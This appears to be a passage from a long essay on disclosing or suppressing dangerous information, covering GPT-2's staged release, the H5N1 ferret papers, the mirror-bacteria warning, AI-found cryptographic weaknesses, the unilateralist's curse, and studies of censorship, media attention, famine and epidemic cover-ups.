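Researchers may not need to withhold all of their work to lower the risk. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes eight levels of openness for AI research, from a bare idea, through papers, training data and trained models, to a finished product that anyone can use. The less researchers share, the more skill other people need to reproduce the result. Researchers can also release their work in stages, watching how people use each part before publishing the next.

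In 2019, OpenAI temporarily withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. It released a small version in February and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Hagendorff noted that other organisations had put similar tools online in the meantime. GPT-2 looks harmless today, so the delay probably prevented very little harm, though it also had few drawbacks.

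### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in Rotterdam had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately done something similar with a hybrid virus. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. A strain that kept this death rate and spread like ordinary flu could cause a pandemic far worse than the one in 1918.

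Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both projects, asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials who needed those details would receive them privately.

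Nobody could make this compromise work. The government had no quick way to decide who should see the full papers, and laws on exports and freedom of information made it hard to send them to some people but not others. Laboratories that monitored bird flu wanted the list of mutations to look for in wild and farmed birds. Many were in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam, where people had died of the disease and the original virus samples came from. Withholding the results from those countries could have made them less willing to share further samples.

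In February 2012, 22 people, most of them flu specialists, met at the World Health Organization and favoured full publication after a delay. The American board met again in March to review revised manuscripts. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board changed its advice and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed the decision on Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the agenda and the speakers to get this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

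Flu scientists at a meeting in Malta heard about Fouchier's result before the board did, so by the time anyone responsible for security had a say, the idea was public and only the data could still be withheld. The researchers and journals made the final decision on publication, although the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence first. Newspapers explained the danger to the public without listing the mutations, but laboratories watching for a natural pandemic needed to know which mutations to look for.

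Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because very few people have both the skill to use such a paper and a wish to start a pandemic. It would have been better to hold a review before the experiments. As Bostrom notes, people who worry about a piece of information can choose not to produce it, which leaves nothing to censor. Flu researchers did something similar in January 2012, when they paused such experiments, initially for 60 days but eventually for a year.

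### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Chemists have made mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA for years, and some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in an article in *Science*, published with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought the ability to make such an organism was probably at least a decade away.

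The warning about mirror cells was a clear attention hazard. The goal of building one was already public, but hardly anyone had seen a mirror cell as a possible weapon. Any future attacker could now learn from the warning that it might be among the worst weapons anyone could make.

The scientists had good reasons to publish anyway. The people most likely to build a mirror bacterium in the next few years were publicly funded researchers who meant no harm. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped because of the danger. Nobody could ask a whole field to give up a goal, or ask its funders to stop paying for it, without explaining why. The warning also did nothing to shorten the years of difficult and expensive work an attacker would face.

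The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, rather than any government, decided how to disclose the danger. They first told other specialists, and brought in experts on immunology, ecology and biosecurity who might have found a fatal flaw in the argument. Many of the scientists had themselves started out as sceptics. They could describe the danger without revealing how to make the bacteria, largely because no method existed yet. If someone had found a cheap way to make a mirror bacterium in 2024, a public warning would have been much harder to justify.

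### Announcing a weakness without naming it

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals could not use them to break into one.

That autumn's discoveries were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. Broken encryption would not wipe out humanity by itself, but AI companies may also have to decide whether to withhold discoveries that could.

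The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said that questions about the secrecy were for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government. The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

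In computer security, people who find a flaw normally tell those who can fix it before telling everyone else. In this case, doing so also let the authorities give most users the advice they needed without revealing how to carry out an attack. That advice is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which these weaknesses do not affect.

Advice to defenders can also help attackers. The NSA's guidance listed encryption methods that operators should remove. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, used the guidance to work out which type of algorithm was probably affected. Other experts passed on what they had heard from their own sources. A foreign intelligence agency could read all of this and learn that such a weakness was worth searching for.

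The warnings also led some people to think that AI had cracked modern encryption, though experts said there was no evidence of this, according to Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Soghoian, a security and privacy expert, feared that frightened organisations would break their systems by replacing them in a rush.

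Withholding the attack methods was clearly right while so many systems remained exposed. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge, because they reveal both the danger and part of the means of attack. The names would help a hospital that can't afford to replace everything at once decide what to replace first, but they would also help an attacker decide where to start.

### The unilateralist's curse

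In all three cases, several people or groups held the same information. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this creates a problem even if everyone involved is careful and well-meaning. If any holder can release the information, whoever is most optimistic about releasing it effectively decides for everyone.

Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With 50 laboratories, it would be 92%. In general, if *N* holders each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a wrongful release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

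This calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that read the same journals and consult the same advisers tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure for ten of them below 40%. If they always agreed, it would be 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he told nobody until war broke out, when he confided in fellow physicists. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project, but a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to start it. Joliot-Curie is a better example, because several groups were measuring the same thing in 1939 and Szilard's plan to delay publication failed when Joliot-Curie's group would not wait.

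Someone who holds the information can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to the other holders. Before publishing, they should imagine that every other holder has considered the same question and decided against it, and then ask whether publishing still seems wise. In a simple mathematical model, Bostrom and colleagues found that the apparent benefit a holder should require before acting rises quickly with the number of holders, nearly doubling from two holders to four.

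The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a warning. If ten people must all approve a warning and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can veto a resolution. A company in which every manager can stop bad news has the same problem.

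What matters is how many of the ten have to agree:

| Holders who must favour release | Chance of releasing something that should stay secret | Chance of withholding something that should come out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Almost zero |
| 2 of 10 | 9% | Almost zero |
| 6 of 10 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 9 of 10 | Almost zero | 9% |
| 10 of 10 | Almost zero | 40% |

Requiring one colleague to agree cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 40% to 9%. A majority vote nearly eliminates both wrongful release and wrongful withholding, though real committees do much worse because their members share biases and persuade one another. A vote is impossible when the people holding the information don't know who else has it, or would have to reveal it to find out.

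Wrongly publishing information is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because publication cannot be undone. This is a good reason to strictly limit the release of information about how to cause a catastrophe. It is a much weaker reason to withhold information about the danger itself, because the catastrophe may happen before that information is released.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group, to existing law or to a vote, even if they disagree. They concede that history does not clearly support them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this concession.

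"The Unilateralist's Curse" argues that someone deciding whether to release dangerous information should defer to the others who could release it, for example by imagining how they would vote. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers seems to be a counterexample. The paper replies that people may remember the brave leaks that worked out well and forget the ones that didn't. It also suggests that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to read the Pentagon Papers. This would justify Ellsberg's leak, but it greatly weakens the principle, since a leaker can usually imagine a public that is on his side. A better reply is that Ellsberg revealed how badly a war was going and gave nobody a weapon. The case for deferring to others is strongest for information about how to cause a catastrophe, where one person's mistake could kill people who had no say.

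### Keeping secrecy honest

These arguments assume that people withhold information to protect others, but they often have their own interests to protect as well. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders access to secrets "is the chief source of their power". Bostrom also expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields. The flu specialists who met in Geneva had careers in the kind of research they were judging. The NSA, which was consulted about the encryption announcement, has a professional interest in weaknesses that others don't know about. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses in this case, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

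Outsiders also can't correct errors in work they never see. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can check a complete attack on a cipher by running the code, but experts may need to check a subtler result's proof and whether it proves the right thing. The British agency's confirmation is reassuring about the December discoveries, but independent cryptographers would normally test such a claim in public. In the case of Bothe's graphite measurement, secrecy kept Fermi's correct result from the Germans, and their own wartime secrecy made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake.

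Restrictions also tend to grow. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a "first look" at significant findings. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. This resembles the American rule that makes ideas about nuclear weapons secret as soon as they are conceived, but it would apply to mathematics that protects ordinary people's bank accounts.

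OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He is probably right that others will find the same weaknesses eventually, but a delay can still help if defenders use it to replace the weak systems. That is a reason to keep a particular discovery secret for a limited time, though a poor reason to stop research that would find other weaknesses.

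Institutions can also call information dangerous when it is merely embarrassing, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it hid its plutonium experiments on patients. An AI company could describe a report on its poor security as an information hazard. Parts of the report might really be hazardous, so someone outside the company has to be able to check which parts are.

Outside review is the most obvious safeguard. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the safety concerns together, and the following year a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines. Scientific journals later agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice on them. Bostrom would also bring in people from outside the field, who have less to gain from the outcome. In the encryption case, Soghoian wants the government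 to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk publicly. But reviewers are not independent if the process that selects and informs them is biased, which was Osterholm's complaint about the bird flu meeting.

An expiry date makes people who want to keep information secret justify the secrecy again. The Moynihan Commission proposed that classified information should become public after ten years unless an agency certified that it was still sensitive. Deadlines are much shorter in software security. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. These deadlines suit flaws that someone can repair. They make no sense for the design of a pathogen, which may be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, or more so as the necessary equipment gets cheaper.

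A company can also disclose a secret in full to a regulator while the public gets a summary. The regulator can then check whether the missing details are as dangerous as the company claims. California's new reporting law for AI companies works this way, but this arrangement protects the public only if the regulator has no reason of its own to keep the information secret. The Atomic Energy Commission had such a reason, because it was supposed to promote nuclear energy as well as make it safe.

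In December, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to a government and told the public that they were withholding something and why, but they did not say when they would publish the rest. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Even after that, spies could use the methods on old messages they had stored. This makes it hard to choose a publication date, but the companies could have independent cryptographers review the decision every year.

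## What withheld or released information does to attention and action

People who argue about whether to publish information about a danger usually assume that public knowledge of it will change what happens. For that to be true, withholding the information has to keep people from learning it, and learning it has to change their opinions. Public attention then has to make governments act early enough to reduce the damage. No study has observed an existential catastrophe, so nobody has measured all these steps together for the worst dangers. Researchers have measured the steps separately, in cases such as Chinese internet censorship, a television film about nuclear war, famines and epidemics.

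### How well censorship keeps people ignorant

China's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign news sites. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a computer abroad, gets around the blocks. In the mid-2010s even a student could afford a VPN, but few people used one. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether students stayed uninformed because they couldn't reach the news or because they didn't want it.

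In November 2015 Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already had a way around the firewall and randomly chose 963 of the others to receive 18 months' free use of a fast tool for bypassing it, worth $25 a month. They also encouraged 650 of the 963 to read foreign news, using newsletters that described the blocked sites for two months and four short quizzes over another two. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

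Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs. Fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. The newsletters made no difference either, so most students can't simply have been unaware that the sites existed.

The quizzes raised reading of the *New York Times* among encouraged students who had activated the tool from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and these students were still reading it a year after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it. Chen and Yang doubt that $2.50 could have overcome a serious fear of punishment. They think students had expected foreign news to tell them little and changed their minds once they had read some. Yang later told the American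 Economic Association that "We need to tell people where to look", but his own newsletters had done that without success.

By the end, the encouraged students could answer about one more of seven questions about recent censored events. They expected slower economic growth, trusted the central government less and were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to study abroad. But they were no more likely to report joining protests or voting in local elections.

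The news also did not spread far by itself. If a student knew about a censored event, each roommate was about 13 percentage points more likely to know too. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate giving every student the tool. In the simulation, free access alone raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers, a leak of records on offshore companies, by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement brought the share to 98%.

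The participants were students at elite universities, about a quarter of them left the study before the last survey, and most of the results on attitudes and behaviour were self-reported. News about Chinese politics also differs from a warning about human extinction. But few experiments have measured censorship so directly, and this one suggests that censorship can work even when people are able to get around it, if they have no reason to try.

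Censorship can also give people a reason to evade it. On 29 September 2014, days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked what users did next in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). About 53% of the people who had been posting from mainland China continued, which they could do only by evading the firewall. Overnight, one VPN rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

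People who downloaded a VPN to keep using Instagram could also reach other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Most of the accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, but views of blocked Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the familiar pattern in which a ban makes people curious about what was banned, because Instagram itself lost users.

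They expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, when people have no substitute for what they lost, and when the state rarely punishes evasion. China blocked Google gradually, slowing it down for years before blocking it completely in 2014. The Open Technology Fund notes in discussing the case that making information slightly harder to get is usually enough to deter people. An emergency can also produce a gateway effect. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the epidemic led people to bypass the firewall for news about the virus, and that they then read about other forbidden subjects as well.

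Suppression therefore works best on information that nobody will miss, which includes most official secrets about catastrophic risks. Americans in 1946 did not usually read medical files from Hiroshima, so nothing in their lives changed when the government classified the files. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* was more like the Instagram block, because it was sudden and public.

### A hundred million people watch a nuclear war

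On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the people who survive it in a nearby town. Estimates of its audience range from over 80 million to more than 100 million. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". In 1965 British officials had predicted that *The War Game* would win support for disarmament, and *The Day After* is the closest thing to a test of that prediction.

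For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) had interviewers telephone national random samples of Americans on the night of the broadcast, some before it and some after. The "unexpected results" in the subtitle were that opinions had hardly changed. This design rules out most other causes, since little else happened in the world during those few hours, but viewers also had almost no time to think or talk to anyone before they were interviewed.

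Two other studies allowed more time. For *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after the film. They found more change in how much people thought and worried about nuclear war than in which policies they wanted. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how much the issue was on people's minds and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent a war. They concluded that reports of the opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact.

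The three studies conflict less than they seem to, because a film can make people worry without changing their views on arms control. All three could also have missed part of the effect, since newspapers and television had discussed the film for weeks before it aired and some people may have reacted before anyone interviewed them. People also chose whether to watch, which makes it hard to compare viewers with everyone else.

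The timing may explain why opinions on policy changed so little. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell points out that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* appeared. Most viewers had heard the case against nuclear weapons many times, and probably few believed a nuclear war would be bearable. British viewers in 1965 had seen much less of that case on television, so *The War Game* might have changed more minds. The American results therefore only partly contradict Trend and his colleagues.

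The film may have had its greatest effect on President Reagan, who watched it at Camp David on 10 October, more than a month before the public, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". In January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, he had an election coming, and dangerous relations with Moscow had given his advisers their own reasons to want a change. Nobody can separate the film's influence from these other factors. If Craig is right, though, no survey of the public could have detected the film's main effect.

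### Telling people about nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a better subject for an experiment than the horror of the blast, because many people know little about it. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons through an online panel. Only 7.5% of American respondents and 3.2% of British respondents said they understood the subject well from recent media or culture. Slightly more remembered it from the 1980s.

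Ingram showed half of each national group two infographics for one minute. The graphics summarised research suggesting that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three Hiroshima-sized bombs over mostly rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants said how strongly they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

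| Supporters of a nuclear strike on Russia | Not shown the infographics | Shown the infographics |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans (750 in each group) | 158 (21.1%) | 131 (17.5%) |
| Democrats | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |
| Other Americans | 62 | 65 |
| All Britons (750 in each group) | 157 (20.9%) | 135 (18.0%) |
| Conservatives | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) |
| Other Britons | 119 | 108 |

Ingram reports that support for retaliation was 16% lower among informed Americans and 13% lower among informed Britons, which are differences of 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Neither difference is statistically significant on a standard two-sided test, although he describes the results as significant. If the infographics had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the American one about 8% of the time, and one as large as the British one about 15% of the time. When the two countries are combined,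 support is 17.7% among informed respondents and 21.0% among the rest, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. So the infographics probably reduced support for retaliation, but only a little.

He emphasises the larger falls in support among Democrats and Conservatives, whose parties were in power. But the table shows 30 fewer Democrats supporting a strike in the informed group and only 27 fewer Americans overall, so support among other Americans was slightly higher in that group. There is no obvious reason why nuclear winter should frighten only Democrats. Small subgroups often produce such patterns by chance, and another survey might find a different one.

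The infographics also gave figures for people killed directly, so it isn't clear that the information about famine changed anyone's mind. Still, a three-point difference is a reasonable effect for one minute of viewing. Ingram's infographics told many people something new, while the two-hour film in the *Day After* studies told most people what they already knew.

Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, argue that to change minds, a message against using nuclear weapons should be new, appeal to something people care about, and survive a reply from the other side. Most experiments don't test the last condition because they show people only one argument. Sagan and Valentino gave Americans arguments about the legality of nuclear weapons, their military usefulness and the precedent that using them would set, and also tested the effect of hearing the opposing case.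 Most effects were small, and counterarguments largely cancelled them. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports one exception, the warning about precedent. People who heard that an American nuclear strike might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies stayed less willing to support one.

Ingram's participants saw no rebuttal to the infographics, though he told them that scientists still disagree about the scale of nuclear winter. In a real crisis, someone would go on television to say the models are exaggerated. The three-point effect he found may therefore overstate what a public campaign could achieve, although a campaign could also last for years.

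Information about war can make people more or less cautious. The War Prevention Initiative summarises two American experiments in which vivid descriptions of a nuclear strike's consequences lowered support for such a strike. But *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, found that people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the number of American soldiers expected to die rose. A government that releases casualty forecasts for its own troops but withholds those for foreign civilians could therefore increase support for a nuclear attack without lying.

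Even when beliefs change, policy preferences may stay the same. Vranka (2024) studies arguments about what nuclear weapons cause or prevent, and notes that it is hard to turn a change of belief into support for either deterrence or disarmament. But experiments on policymakers suggest that public preferences have some effect on their willingness to support using nuclear weapons, so a shift of a few points among voters could matter if the decision were close.

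### Does news coverage make governments act?

Governments send more help to disasters that get more coverage, but this is weak evidence that coverage increases aid, because the worst disasters attract both reporters and aid. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, 2007) addresses this problem by comparing disasters that happened on quiet news days with those that coincided with other newsworthy events, such as the Olympic Games. It covers about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. The Olympics are a useful comparison because they take up television time without affecting the severity of a disaster in another country.

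News coverage influenced whether the United States sent disaster relief, and some victims got none because of what else was on television that week. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. A disaster on the busiest news days needed about six times as many as one on the quietest.

This is strong evidence that attention can cause a government to act, though it applies mainly to borderline cases. An earthquake that kills 50,000 people will lead the news and receive aid even during the Olympics. Sending relief is also an easy decision, since it costs a rich government little and offends almost nobody. Abandoning a weapons programme or restricting a profitable industry is much harder.

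*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, examines governments that answered to the people affected. It compares 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992 and measures how much public food distribution rose when harvests fell. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in food distribution. In a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the others, the rise was about 2.3%. Regional-language newspapers accounted for the pattern, plausibly because they carried local news to local voters. States with many newspaper readers may also differ in other ways, such as having better-organised voters. The study adjusts for several of these differences, but some doubt remains because it had no outside event, such as the Olympics, that changed news coverage for unrelated reasons.

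The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. In his account, a free press informs the government about conditions in remote districts and makes ministers afraid of losing office if they do nothing. China had neither safeguard during the famine of 1958–61, which killed around 30 million people. The authorities punished anyone who brought bad news. Local officials reported imaginary harvests to please their superiors, and there were no independent newspapers to correct the reports. According to Sen, the authorities at one point believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

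The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. The British colonial government discouraged reporting of it until *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, printed photographs of the starving in August and attacked official policy in October. Large-scale relief followed. India has had food crises since independence in 1947, but no famine on that scale.

Critics reply that some democracies have come close to famine, such as Niger in 2005, and that whether these cases count depends on how many deaths make a famine. Democracies are also usually richer, and wealth by itself prevents famines, but it cannot explain India's record because India was very poor for decades after 1947.

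Sen himself noticed a more serious limit. India's free press reported sudden starvation very well but paid far less attention to chronic hunger, which looked the same every day. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that nearly four million fewer Indians would have died each year if India's ordinary death rate had been as low as China's. At that rate, India lost more people to everyday deprivation every eight years than China had lost in its famine. The risk of nuclear war is more like chronic hunger than famine, because it has been present for eighty years with no single event to photograph.

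### What a few weeks' delay can cost

Epidemics are the clearest example of how concealment can cause deaths, because an infection keeps spreading while officials stay silent. The first known patients with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) fell ill in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. A team of experts investigated in January, but their report was marked top secret, and Chinese law treated infectious diseases as state secrets until the health ministry announced them. On 11 February 2003, provincial officials disclosed 305 cases and said the outbreak was under control.

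In February 2003 a doctor who had treated SARS patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Doctors in those countries didn't recognise the disease, and many caught it. In early April China's health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to television stations that one military hospital alone had 60. *Time* magazine published his account, and on 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official count from 37 to 339.

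SARS killed 774 people worldwide before health authorities stopped it in July 2003. Honest reporting that January might have prevented the outbreaks in Hong Kong and Toronto. Despite the delay, authorities could stop the disease before it caused a pandemic because patients were most infectious after they had become visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them.

China then built an online system that let hospitals report strange infections to Beijing without going through local officials. In December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan began to see an unusual pneumonia, local health officials told hospitals to consult them before using the system. On 30 December Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who would die of COVID-19 in February, warned former classmates in a private chat group. The police summoned him on 3 January and made him sign a statement that he had spread rumours. That day the national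 health authorities ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Officials said publicly that they had found no clear evidence of spread between people. In a confidential teleconference on 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials that the situation was severe. The public first heard on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and the government locked down Wuhan three days later.

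Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated what the delay had cost in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (2020). They built a model of the epidemic using phone-location data on how people moved between Chinese cities. It put the number of infections in mainland China by the end of February at about 114,000. They then ran it again with the same measures starting earlier:

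| Start of the measures | Reduction in cases by the end of February | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 66% | About 39,000 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | About 16,000 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | About 6,000 |

The reductions are so large because cases were roughly tripling every week. Acting one week earlier would have left about a third as many cases, and acting three weeks earlier would have left about a twentieth.

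These figures estimate what earlier action would have achieved. Journalists and politicians have often quoted them as the harm done by the cover-up, but the model does not include censorship, and honest reporting would have led to earlier action only some of the time. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, doctors knew of a few dozen patients and nobody had published the virus's genome. Hardly any government would have closed a city of 11 million people on that evidence, however free its press. After 23 January the whole world could see what was happening in Wuhan, yet Italy, Britain and the United States waited until March to impose strict measures.

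The percentages are therefore an upper limit on the share of those Chinese cases that censorship caused. If openness in early January would have had an even chance of bringing the measures forward by one week, and otherwise would have changed nothing, the expected reduction would be 33%, which is half the figure in the table but still tens of thousands of infections. The model also covers only China, and only until the end of February, so its results don't establish whether earlier control in Wuhan would have prevented the pandemic or only postponed it.

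### Which findings apply to existential risks

The evidence on censorship probably applies most directly to existential risks, and censorship could have a stronger effect there than in Beijing. Chinese students could compare official news with things they saw themselves, such as smog or a closed factory. People can't tell from everyday experience how often false alarms have nearly started a nuclear war, or how an unreleased AI model behaved in testing. They are also less likely to notice that information is missing if they have never had a reason to look for it.

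The opinion studies are directly relevant because they are about nuclear war itself, but they measure the effects of only minutes or hours of exposure, whereas governments have kept some facts quiet for decades. A lifetime of silence might have a much larger effect than one film, but this can't be tested by experiment because researchers would have to withhold information from much of a country for decades.

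The studies of disaster relief are a poorer guide because they involved disasters that had already happened, with victims to film and an obvious way to help. An existential risk has to be reduced beforehand. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. News coverage might therefore push governments to respond to a catastrophe but not to prevent one.

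How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the danger grows. An engineered pandemic would spread in the way Lai and colleagues modelled, so a week of silence could do just as much harm, or more if the virus were deadlier. A nuclear war could destroy most of its targets within hours, too fast for news reports to help, but its effects on harvests would take months, and countries that knew about them in advance could store food. Nobody knows whether a disastrous failure of an AI system would leave weeks to react or only minutes. For the fastest dangers, people would need the information years in advance, when there is no event to report and voters have little interest in preparation.

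## The argument that suppression is itself a threat

Some critics of secrecy argue that it makes a catastrophe more likely, as well as leaving people unprepared for one. J. Robert Oppenheimer (1953) made this case in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, when the US government classified most of the important facts about the nuclear arms race. He had run Los Alamos during World War II and still advised the government. He wanted Americans to learn the main facts years before the danger reached its height.

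### "Too secret for discussion"

Oppenheimer could not publish the facts himself. He had to describe the arms race "without revealing anything", so he gave only a rough guess that the Soviet Union was about four years behind. He argued that this lead would soon stop mattering, because once each country could destroy the other, America's twenty-thousandth bomb would do little to offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

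Oppenheimer thought secrecy had already damaged the thinking of people close to the government. A former president, evidently Truman, had publicly doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb, although officials had briefed him on the evidence. General Groves, who no longer had access to that evidence, had expressed the same doubt. A senior air defence officer had said that American policy was to protect the country's bombers and not really the country. Oppenheimer thought people made such mistakes when facts were "too secret for discussion, and thus for thought". When officials can't discuss a fact, others can't correct their conclusions about it.

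The officer is a weaker example than Truman. Later strategists deliberately prioritized protecting the bombers, because an enemy gains little from a surprise attack if the other side can still strike back. But they reached that view by arguing about it at length, which is what Oppenheimer wanted.

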